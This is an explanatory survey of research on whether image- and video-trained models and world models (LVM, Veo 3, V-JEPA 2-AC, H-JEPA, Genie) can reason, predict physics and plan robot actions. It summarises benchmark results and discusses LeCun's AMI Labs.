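Models that learned mostly from text reason well in symbols but still misread pictures. If models can learn general problem-solving from visual data, those trained on images and video with little or no text should be able to solve problems. Researchers have tested several such models since 2024 and found them good at some puzzles but unreliable at basic physics. Most of these models contain more language than the term "video-only" suggests.

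### A model with no words

The Large Vision Model of 2024 came closest to doing without language. Bai, Geng and colleagues asked in *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* how far a model could get from pixels alone. They converted each image into 256 tokens from a fixed codebook and trained transformers with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the next token, as a language model does. The training data contained 420 billion tokens from 1.64 billion images, and no text. Single still images made up 88.5 percent of the data, so very little of it was video.

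Bai and colleagues arranged the images into "visual sentences" of up to 16 pictures. One sentence might contain frames from a video, and another might alternate photographs with maps of how far away each part of the scene is. The sequence includes no description of the task, so the model has to infer it from the pattern.

This also lets users instruct the model without words. A user shows it seven photographs, each followed by its depth map, and then an eighth photograph. The model generates the next image in the sequence, which should be the eighth depth map. Prompted with examples like these, it located marked points on objects with 81.2 percent accuracy in a dataset it had never trained on, while three specialized models scored between 68.0 and 78.6 percent.

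Its reasoning was much weaker. It solved three of ten problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of abstract patterns. Each problem had five options, so random guessing would do at least that well about a third of the time. On 900 simpler synthetic puzzles, it scored 94 percent when the pattern involved size (guessing gives 50 percent), but only 45 percent for shape and 42 percent for colour (guessing gives 33 percent). It also failed at sequences of digits and at counting.

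Even this model learned from more than raw pixels. Its data included outlines of objects, skeletons drawn over people, and sets of photographs that people had sorted into the same category. These contain no words, but they reflect human decisions about what matters in a picture, and Levine thinks such decisions give text its advantage.

### The same puzzles as pictures and as text

In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues made the most direct comparison between video and language training. They froze CogVideoX1.5-5B, a video diffusion model, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model of similar size, and trained only small add-on components for each on the same examples.

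The language model read each puzzle and wrote its solution as text. For the video model, the researchers turned each example into a short clip that showed the unsolved puzzle for the first half and the solution for the second. Given a new puzzle as the first frame, the model generated a clip, and the last frame was its answer. It received the same neutral text input every time, so it had no written instructions.

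One test was ARC-AGI, in which each task gives two to five examples of a coloured grid changing according to an unstated rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. With two attempts, the video model solved 16.75 percent of the tasks and the language model 8 percent. With one attempt, the video model solved 12.5 percent, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o and 21 percent for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

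For the other puzzles, Acuaviva and colleagues varied the number of training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent after 100 and 500 examples.

| Puzzle | Video model, 100 | Language model, 100 | Video model, 500 | Language model, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (21 by 21) | 94 | 0.5 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Same maze, after training on 13 by 13 mazes | 59 | 0 | 88.5 | 6 |
| Shortest path | 70 | 5 | 91 | 32 |
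| Sudoku (9 by 9) | 60 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| Sudoku (4 by 4) | 91 | 78 | 94 | 86 |
| Hitori (a number puzzle) | 92 | 28 | 94 | 64 |
| Connect 4, winning move | 85 | 69 | 89 | 69 |
| Chess, checkmate in one move | 8 | 24 | 20 | 44 |

The video model learned almost all of these tasks faster than the language model, often much faster. Chess was the exception, probably because the language model's training data included a lot of text about chess. The language model caught up on some puzzles when it had more examples. With 5,000 examples, it solved 92.5 percent of the mazes, but it still trailed the video model on full-size Sudoku, 55 percent to 86 percent.

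These puzzles are abstract, so the result is more interesting than a better score at describing photographs. But the video model's advantage may come partly from receiving the grids as pictures, rather than from its training on video. In a 21 by 21 grid written as text, a cell and the one below it are at least 21 symbols apart, whereas in a picture they touch. The experiments with cellular automata, in which cells change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, fit this explanation. The video model needed far fewer examples when the cells formed a two-dimensional grid, but neither model was consistently better when they formed a single row.

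The way each model produces its answer could matter too. A diffusion model refines the whole grid at once, while the language model had to write its solution cell by cell, without working anything out first. Acuaviva and colleagues don't report results for the same video model without its pretraining, which would be a useful control. They did test whether Gemma, a vision-language model, benefits from seeing Sudoku as a picture. After 1,000 examples, it solved 6 percent of puzzles from text, 6 percent from text and picture together, and none from the picture alone. So giving a model an image of the grid isn't enough by itself.

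Results also varied widely between video models. On ConceptARC, a set of similar tasks sorted by concept, the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 averaged 41 percent and CogVideoX 33 percent, but the 13-billion-parameter LTX-13B averaged 24 percent, the same as the best fine-tuned language models. Acuaviva and colleagues suspect that LTX compresses its video too heavily. Wan2.1 scored 83 percent on tasks about counting, compared with 13 percent for the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3, but it scored zero on tasks about order, where Qwen3 scored 27 percent.

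These results support the visual-skill claim and suggest that the skill covers more than recognizing things. They do not test the transfer claim, because the video model cannot answer questions posed in words.

### Solving a maze by generating a video

Acuaviva and colleagues trained their models on each kind of puzzle. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) instead tested Google's video generator Veo 3 without training it on the tasks. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved the task. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven on which they measured performance.

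In the maze test, Veo 3 receives a picture of white paths between black walls, with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. It also receives an instruction to animate the red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on the green circle, without touching the black areas. Veo 3 gives its answer as an eight-second video (192 frames), without writing down a route. A program follows the red circle from frame to frame. The attempt fails if the red circle crosses a wall, jumps, or never reaches the goal, or if the goal moves.

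Veo 3 solved 78 percent of 5 by 5 mazes at least once in ten tries. Its predecessor Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14 percent. That is rapid progress, but counting the best of ten tries is generous, since a score of 78 percent is compatible with an average success rate as low as 14 percent on a single try. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written as text, but worse on 9 by 9 mazes and on mazes given as images.

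Veo 3 could also do many tasks that Wiedemer and colleagues believe it wasn't trained for, such as outlining the edges in a photograph or removing a background. It was less reliable at tasks that involve several steps of logic. It popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one of 12 videos, and it did worse than chance on visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object. Its results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked to mirror a random pattern, it scored 68 percent with the best prompt and 4 percent with the worst.

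Wiedemer and colleagues call this kind of problem-solving "chain-of-frames", after the written chain of thought that helps language models. They expect video models to become general-purpose models for vision, as language models did for text. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested Veo 3, in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, and found promising behaviour over short stretches but weaknesses in long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They concluded that such models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) takes a more favourable view of how well video models generalize, though some circles in its maze runs pass through walls, vanish or teleport.

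Later work suggests that the name "chain-of-frames" is misleading. A language model writes its reasoning in order, so each step can build on the one before, whereas a video diffusion model starts with noise in every frame and removes it from all the frames together. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) found that such models settle on a route through a maze in the first few denoising steps. They can therefore handle long mazes only if someone chains several videos together, starting each from the last frame of the one before.

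*Memento* (2026) attributes the failure on long problems to a single video never establishing an intermediate result that later steps can rely on. It confirms that chaining helps with mazes, where one frame shows everything the model needs to continue, but chaining doesn't help when the model has to remember something the frame doesn't show. This is a serious limitation for general reasoning because most problems involve keeping track of things that aren't in view.

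### Laws of motion, or familiar examples

A video generator that predicts what happens next might have learned how objects move, or it might be imitating similar clips. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true of a released model because they don't know what it was trained on. So Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained their own video diffusion models on videos of simulated balls that obey exact physical laws (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*).

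In the simplest simulation, a ball rolls across the screen at constant speed. The model sees three frames, which is enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. Training speeds ranged from 1 to 4 units. Kang and colleagues measured the average difference between the ball's speed in the generated video and its true speed. Their main large model, which had 310 million parameters and was trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. The measuring method alone gives an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Neither more data nor a bigger model reliably reduced the out-of-range error.

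Models trained only on videos of slow balls (1 to 1.25 units) and fast balls (3.75 to 4) tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled one of the two groups. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball that was rolling right turn around and roll left. These models had clearly not learned that a ball keeps its speed and direction, which is one of the simplest laws of motion.

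The models seem to have matched each new case to the most similar training example. Colour mattered most in this matching, followed by size, speed and then shape. When the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, a blue ball turned into a square as soon as the model began generating frames, in all 1,400 tests that paired colour and shape in new ways.

The models did better at combining familiar things. Kang and colleagues also simulated more complicated scenes, each with four types of object chosen from eight, which gives 70 possible combinations. They tested the model on ten combinations that it had never seen. When it had trained on six other combinations, people judged 67 percent of its videos physically implausible. With 30 combinations that fell to 18 percent, and with 60 to 10 percent. (The larger sets also had more videos.)

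A model trained on a large share of the world's video would rarely be given a speed or size outside the range of its training data, so imitation might often be enough. When the gap between slow and fast balls was narrower, the models correctly predicted motion at the speeds in between. But general intelligence includes dealing with situations unlike those in training, and these models failed to do that. They were also tiny, with at most 456 million parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

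### Checking generated videos against real physics

Real-world tests use released models. The best known is Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). It consists of eight-second films of 66 physical experiments, such as falling dominoes, each shot from three angles. A model gets either the first three seconds or a single frame from the moment before the event, plus a written description, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

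They filmed every experiment twice, because even identical set-ups never turn out exactly the same. The second take serves as the standard for a perfect score. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, revised the scoring so that every video counts equally:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{M} \min\left(1, \frac{v_M}{r_M}\right)\right]$$

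Here $v$ compares the generated video with the first real take, and $r$ compares the second real take with the first. MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels, so lower is better. The sum covers three measures of overlap, which compare where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. A model scores 100 percent if its video is at least as close to the first take as the second take is.

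Rädsch and colleagues also found that 69 of the original test's 198 descriptions were unclear or wrong, and that 59 videos contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. Fixing these problems and the scoring reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs among six models, so older Physics-IQ rankings are not very trustworthy.

Scores on the revised test are still low. In October 2026, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reported 43.6 percent for its best model that starts from a single frame and 45.1 percent for its best model that starts from a video clip, although both had been tuned for physical plausibility. The model that starts from a clip scored 57.7 percent on where things move, but 38.3 percent when the timing also had to be right.

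Matching a recording is a demanding standard, since a generated video can obey the laws of physics and still differ from the recording. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) instead tests whether generated videos obey those laws. A ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels, whatever its speed or the strength of gravity. Two pendulums of equal length should swing in time with each other even if one is heavier. Software tracks the objects in the video and checks whether such relationships hold. The test has 40 tasks, including ones about light, melting ice and magnets.

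The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. Fifteen points are for keeping objects visible and continuous, and the other 85 depend on physics, so the best model earned at least half of the physics points. The eight models did not include Google's Veo or OpenAI's Sora.

Video models also get everyday events wrong. In 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues reported that Veo 3 showed a falling glass that didn't break and stood itself upright after landing, though people expect video to teach models that a falling glass breaks. Veo 3 also couldn't tie two ropes together without impossible movements. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current generators have learned regularities that usually agree with physics, such as things falling downward, but don't follow physical laws as strict rules.

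### Learning to see without captions

Visual training has uses besides generating video. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (ICCV 2025), David Fan and colleagues trained vision encoders on about 2 billion web images without captions and compared them with encoders trained on the same images with captions, as SigLIP is. The caption-free encoders improved more as they grew, up to 7 billion parameters, and matched the caption-trained ones on average across a wide range of questions about images.

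An encoder can therefore learn to see well without learning from text. But Fan and colleagues attached each encoder by late fusion to a language model, which produced the answers, and trained the pair on written questions and answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim about visual skill but provides little evidence about where reasoning comes from. Language also influenced the image collection, because its makers had used the captions to decide which images to include.

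### How much language is in a "video-only" model

The systems in this section differ greatly in how much they owe to language.

| System | Language in training | Language in use |
|---|---|---|
| Large Vision Model (Bai and colleagues) | None, but some images carry human labels in visual form | None |
| Simulated balls (Kang and colleagues) | None | None |
| CogVideoX (Acuaviva and colleagues) | Text paired with video | One fixed, neutral text input |
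| Veo 3 (Wiedemer and colleagues) | Text paired with video | Written instructions, which a language model rewrites |
| Generators in the physics tests | Text paired with video | A description of the experiment |
| Caption-free encoders (Fan and colleagues) | None in the encoder | A language model reads the question and answers it |

Veo 3's results are the hardest to interpret because a language model rewrites each instruction before the video generator receives it, and could solve the puzzle in the process. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so the video generator likely solved those itself.

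Text prompts can also help video models with physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, the model may have learned about gravity or may just be following a prompt that mentions falling. One model in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* scored 36.0 percent on Physics-IQ with the ordinary prompt and 43.6 percent with an expanded one. Both runs started from the same frames, so the gain came from the longer prompt.

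The two systems in the table that generate images without any language are also the weakest reasoners. One barely beat chance on an IQ test, and the other could not keep a ball rolling at constant speed. Video models may get their problem-solving from captions, but the gap could also come from size or training data, since these two systems are much smaller than Veo 3 probably is and one trained only on simulated shapes. Separating these effects would require training two large video generators on the same footage, one with captions and one without, and giving both the same puzzles in the wordless format that Acuaviva and colleagues used.

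## World models that predict the results of actions and plan with them

A video generator predicts how a scene will continue. A robot has to choose between moving its arm left and moving it right, so it needs a separate prediction for each. A world model supplies these. It takes the current state of an environment, $s_t$, and an action, $a_t$, and predicts the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

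A system can feed a world model's prediction back into the model with a second action to predict the state after two actions. Repeating this step lets the system compare whole plans before trying any of them.

### A disputed term

AI researchers usually trace the idea of a world model to 1943, according to the Chinese-language overview *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026). That year, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry in their heads a small model of the outside world and of their own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives before acting. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the term in machine learning in 2018. They trained one network to predict what would happen next in simple video games, and a much smaller one to choose actions using those predictions. LeCun made a world model central to his 2022 plan for autonomous machines. According to *VJEPA* (2026),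 he argued that such machines should learn to predict at several levels and timescales, without having to reconstruct what a camera sees.

People now use the term "world model" for very different things. World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, writes in *Atlas* (2026) that world models "generate, reconstruct, and simulate any possible world". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in the overview by 蒋 that the term now stands for everything current AI systems lack. She adds that nobody knows exactly what a world model should represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce intelligence that generalizes.

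LeCun uses the term "world model" more narrowly. He says he can't imagine an intelligent agent that doesn't predict the consequences of its actions, which rules out a video generator that doesn't take actions as input. His company's website, quoted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), goes further and describes world models that ignore unpredictable details, in line with his argument against predicting pixels. But a video generator that takes actions as input also fits the equation above, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is a worse world model than one that predicts something more abstract.

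### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training repeats three steps:

1. An encoder turns the present frame into vectors.
2. A predictor takes those vectors, plus the action if there is one, and outputs a guess at the vectors for the next frame.
3. The encoder processes the real next frame, and the loss measures how far off the guess was.

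Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used a version of this at Meta to learn from video without actions. They hid patches of a clip and trained the model to predict the features of the hidden patches from the rest. The loss is

$$\lVert P(\Delta, E_{\theta}(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with patches hidden, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta$ tells the predictor which patches to fill in. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the hidden patches.

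An encoder that outputs the same vector for every frame makes this loss zero, because the predictor only has to repeat that vector. Such an encoder would be useless, since it couldn't tell a mug on the table from a mug on the floor. Researchers call this collapse, and the formula includes two guards against it. The "sg" (stop-gradient) keeps training from altering the target, as in the loss that Hwang and colleagues used. The target also comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, whose parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the main encoder's. An encoder with constant output would still have zero loss, but in practice training tends not to produce one.

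*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) guards more directly against the model giving every frame the same vector. It adds a penalty that pushes the vectors for different frames to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, and this penalty is large when the vectors are all the same.

A partial collapse is harder to prevent. In DROID, a collection of recordings of people operating robot arms, the room changes between recordings but hardly at all within one. An encoder can therefore make its vectors both varied and predictable by representing the room and leaving out the robot. When Zhang and colleagues trained on DROID with only the two losses above, their planner scored zero. They fixed this by also training a small network to infer the action taken between two successive states, which is impossible if the vectors omit the robot. The failure supports the earlier worry about LeCun's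 approach, that the features that are easy to predict may not be the ones that matter.

The same pressure also has a benefit: it leads the encoder to drop details such as a leaf's fluttering, because vectors that leave them out are easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation of four rooms, where the model controlled one dot and another drifted and occasionally teleported. In the parts of the model that predicted furthest ahead, the teleporting dot's position became harder to recover, while the controlled dot's position stayed easy to recover. But the model discarded very little in the simulated tasks that involved moving objects, where everything changes at similar speeds. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that predicting features held up better when observations were unpredictable.

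Some unpredictable things matter, such as what a pedestrian will do next, but a standard JEPA makes a single guess. *VJEPA* instead has the predictor assign probabilities to a range of possible futures. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers had studied this idea only in theory and in toy experiments.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video and a million still images.

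The encoder became very good at recognizing movement. On Something-Something v2, which tests recognition of what people's hands are doing with objects, a small classifier attached to the encoder scored 77.3 percent, compared with 50.7 for DINOv2 and 49.9 for SigLIP 2, which both learned from still images. The encoder's training video included unlabelled clips from the same dataset, which probably helped. On ImageNet, where a single picture is enough, it scored slightly below both. It also predicted what a person in a kitchen would do one second later better than any previous model. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, against 27.6 percent for the previous best. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) found that the encoder's features recorded the positions of robot arms and objects more precisely than those of DINOv2 or SigLIP.

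This strongly supports the visual-skill claim and shows that training on video can teach a model about motion if the frames are close enough together. Adding video to increase the training set from 2 million to 22 million samples raised the average over six tests by only 1 point, while a larger encoder added 1.5.

At this stage the model could fill in missing parts of a video but had no input for actions. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. Each action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper's position, angle and opening change over a quarter of a second. The recordings included failures, and the model received no labels for what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded. The whole system was trained on about 16,000 times as much video without actions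 as with them.

### Choosing an action by imagining thousands

V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't output actions. A planner has to search for them, and it uses the cross-entropy method, an optimization technique from the 1990s. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions $a_{1:T}$ that minimize

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T}; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $z$ is the encoding of the current camera image, $s$ is the position of the gripper, and $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal photograph. The search goes like this:

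1. Sample several hundred sequences of actions at random from bell curves centred on zero.
2. Run each sequence through the world model to get the predicted features of the result.
3. Measure how far each prediction is from the goal, and keep the best few sequences.
4. Move the bell curves to the average of those few, set their width to match the spread, and sample again.

After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and starts over.

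Suppose the gripper needs to move 10 centimetres to the right, and the first samples are −8, −3, 1, 4, 9 and 13. The best two are 9 and 13, so the planner draws the next samples from a curve centred on 11 with a spread of 2. If they are 7, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 13, the best two are 10 and 11, and the curve narrows to a spread of 0.5 around 10.5. The planner chooses the samples whose predicted results look most like the photograph, without being given the 10-centimetre distance.

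Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2-AC to plan each action in ten rounds of search with 800 samples per round, which took 16 seconds on one graphics processor. They ran the same search with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator they had adapted to take actions as input, and it took 4 minutes per action with only 80 samples per round. Each predicted result therefore took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 with Cosmos.

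Cosmos and V-JEPA 2-AC were both tested on robot arms in laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Cosmos reached a given position in 80 percent of attempts but never picked up an object and put it somewhere else. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80 percent of attempts with a cup and 50 percent with a box. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that planning works better without predicting pixels, at least at 2025 computing speeds, though Cosmos searched through only a tenth as many sampled actions.

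The next table gives success rates in percent over 20 attempts in two laboratories. Octo is a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Its developers trained it on more than a million recordings, and Assran and colleagues then trained it further on DROID.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
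| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

Oddly, the model did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, but there were only twenty attempts and the longer task came with extra help. The planner received two intermediate photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. In effect, a person had already made the plan and the robot filled in the movements. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

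### Planning further ahead

The photographs were necessary because the planner is greedy. If the cup is on the left and the goal picture shows it on the right with the gripper beside it, moving the empty gripper right makes the scene look more like the goal. The robot has to move left first to get the cup, even though this makes the scene look less like the goal.

Looking further ahead would show that going left is better in the long run, but it takes much more computation. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and 100 million eight-step plans. Prediction errors also add up with each step.

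V-JEPA 2.1, a revised encoder cited in *Touch-JEPA* (2026), appeared in March 2026, but the successors that focus on planning matter most here. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, adds a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time. This model plans in large steps, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the ordinary planner, replacing the photographs a person used to supply. The table gives success rates in percent when the system is given a single goal, with 50 attempts per object and 35 for the drawer.

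| Method | Place a cup | Place a box | Open or close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC alone | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with the second level | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| π0.5-DROID, from a written instruction | 68 | 36 | not reported |

The second level clearly solved the problem with greedy planning, at least for tasks of this length. π0.5-DROID turns images and instructions directly into movements, and its developers used about 77 times as much robot data as the planner's developers did. It can only be compared loosely with the planner, because it follows instructions in words while the planner works from a picture.

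Zhang and colleagues went further and gave each level its own encoder, so that the upper levels can describe the world more coarsely. They started from *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small single-level JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together. When the model controlled a four-legged robot in a simulated maze, success rose from 18 percent with one level to 39 with two and 73 with three, then fell to 63 with four. The upper levels retained the robot's position in the maze but not the pose of its legs. Part of the gain came from measuring distance to the goal in those coarser terms. Using that measure to score results in the ordinary one-level search was enough to raise success well above 18 percent.

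Results elsewhere were less impressive. Adding a third level worsened performance on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train that level. On the real robot recordings in DROID, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned movements with those of the human operator, and no robot carried out the plans. Surprisingly, H-JEPA, which had learned only from the robot data, matched the operator's movements better than two public world models with previously trained encoders, and it used far less computation. The comparison wasn't fair, because the models ran at different frame rates and the public ones ran on only 15 clips, but it leaves some doubt about how much a planner needs internet video.

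Better prediction may not be enough for long plans. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) cites several analyses in which planners fail over long horizons even when the world model's predictions are perfect. The planners fail because they score their progress poorly and can check only a limited number of plans, and training on more video wouldn't fix either problem.

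### Ordinary video in place of driving data

Tong and colleagues asked where the ability to predict the results of actions comes from. They gave a model four frames from a moving robot's camera and an action, and had it generate the next frame. They wrote the actions as text, with numbers for how far to move and turn, so the model needed no new parts. To plan, they sampled 120 sequences of eight actions, each covering two seconds, and kept the five whose predicted final frame looked most like a picture of the goal. They averaged these five into one plan and measured how far it strayed from the robot's actual route.

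In one experiment, one model was trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data, and each of the others was trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data plus 50 billion of another kind. Every mixture produced better routes than navigation data alone. Raw video helped the most, even though it contains no action data.

Repeated data may explain part of the gap, as with the team's visual questions. At 256 tokens per frame, 100 billion tokens is nearly 400 million frames, and collections of robot drives are much smaller. Plain text and captioned images also improved the routes, though less than video did, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the variety of the data.

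In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues fixed the total training data at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1 to 25 percent. Performance had almost stopped improving at 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens. They conclude that a model learns most of what it needs from general training and only a little from task-specific data. However, some of the data that replaced the navigation data was video labelled with descriptions of actions, from a set of about 12 million YouTube examples. This gave the model plenty of other practice at predicting what an action does, so the experiment doesn't show that 1 percent would be enough if the rest were only raw video and text.

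Both experiments, like V-JEPA 2-AC, support the view that a model can first learn by watching how scenes change, and then needs only a small amount of data to learn how its own actions change them. These results seem to weaken Spiegel's argument that interaction has to come first, at least for reaching, grasping and steering.

### LeCun's company

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this programme. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. According to Fortune (2025), he wants his Paris-based company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan complicated sequences of actions. In March 2026, when it was less than three months old, the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new investment. *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup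 Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors.

LeCun said at the time that the first models would come "quickly" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the company planned to publish papers and release some of its technology openly. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. The company is expected to take about five years to have a product to sell, according to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models, said it was still researching and building and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

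H-JEPA came out the following month, with Rabbat and LeCun among its authors. It is the clearest public sign of what the company is working towards, but its results come from small models, mostly in simulation. That is reasonable progress for a laboratory after less than a year, though still a long way from the general-purpose system that the investors are paying for.

### Whether any of this improves reasoning

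The tests so far involve reaching, grasping, opening drawers, pushing blocks, crossing mazes and following short routes. None of the studies above tests its world model on mathematics, logic or any problem posed only in words. Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, and the combined system scored 76.9 percent on TempCompass, but the language model produced the answers. These results support the visual-skill claim and extend it to short-range control, but they don't test the transfer claim.

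One could argue that planning works the same way whatever the subject, because the search procedure doesn't require the state to be a picture of a table. The state could be a half-finished proof, with each new line as an action. There is also some evidence that language models lack this kind of world model where they need one. 蒋 describes a 2024 study of a model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning the map.

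In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean already works out exactly what each step does, so a learned world model would only approximate the checker's results. The hard part is deciding which of the enormous number of possible steps are worth trying, and planners struggle with this even when their predictions are perfect. A world model should be most valuable where nobody can write down the rules, as in a kitchen or a hospital.

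Specifying goals is another obstacle, because V-JEPA 2-AC and H-JEPA both need an encoded image of the desired result. An image can show a cup on a shelf, but it can't specify a fair contract or a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Both teams suggest connecting the world model to language so that people can state goals in words.

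## World models that generate environments for agents to learn in

Planning with a world model slows an agent down when it acts. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, needed 16 seconds to choose each movement. An agent could instead practise beforehand. If a world model can generate what a camera would show after each action, the agent can learn by trial and error in the generated world, then act in the real one without planning each movement. Recorded video doesn't allow this, because it shows the same course of events whatever the agent does.

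Generated worlds are therefore a possible answer to Spiegel's argument that intelligence has to come from interaction. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its world model Genie 2, it argued that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back the training of general embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. Video games have partly eased the shortage, but people have to build each game.

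To turn ordinary video into an environment where agents can learn, developers have to infer what actions people took in the video, train a model to generate the next frame given an action, and train an agent inside that model. The first Genie (2024) covered the first two steps, and Dreamer 4 (2025) covered the last two.

### Inferring the controls from the video

A recording of a video game on YouTube doesn't include the buttons that the player pressed. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a network to infer them. Researchers call the inferred actions latent actions, because the data never shows them directly. The method works like this:

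1. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes.
2. A decoder receives the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and has to predict the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the prediction more accurate.

A code with eight possible values carries only three bits of information, while a colour frame of 160 by 90 pixels contains 43,200 numbers. The encoder can't fit the whole frame into the code, so it has to encode whatever is hardest to predict from the earlier frames. In a platform game, where a character runs and jumps through a scrolling scene, the scenery is fairly predictable, so the main uncertainty is the player's next move, and the codes come to represent moves.

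Bruce and colleagues then discarded the encoder and decoder and kept the eight codes. A separate model with 10.1 billion parameters generated each new frame from the previous frames and a code. They trained it on 30,000 hours of footage from hundreds of platform games. To play, a person supplies a starting picture, such as a sketch or a photograph, and picks a code for each frame. The person has to find out what each code does, as with an unfamiliar controller. A smaller model trained on videos of robot arms learned codes that consistently meant down, up and left.

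The codes also helped an agent learn from video. Bruce and colleagues used them to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, a game Genie had almost certainly never been trained on, then trained an agent to predict the expert's next code. With as few as 200 examples of real button presses for translating codes into buttons, the agent scored as well as one trained on the expert's actual actions. *VideoWorld* (2025) reports that latent actions from unlabelled video can also support tasks that need complex reasoning and planning.

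Actions are easy to infer from videos of platform games and robot arms, because usually only one thing in the picture is being controlled. In a film of a busy street, the least predictable change in the next frame might be a bus moving or the camera turning, and a three-bit code might describe that instead of anyone's action. Genie was also impractical for training agents, because it generated about one frame per second and could draw on only the last 16 frames.

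### Looking for diamonds in an imagined Minecraft

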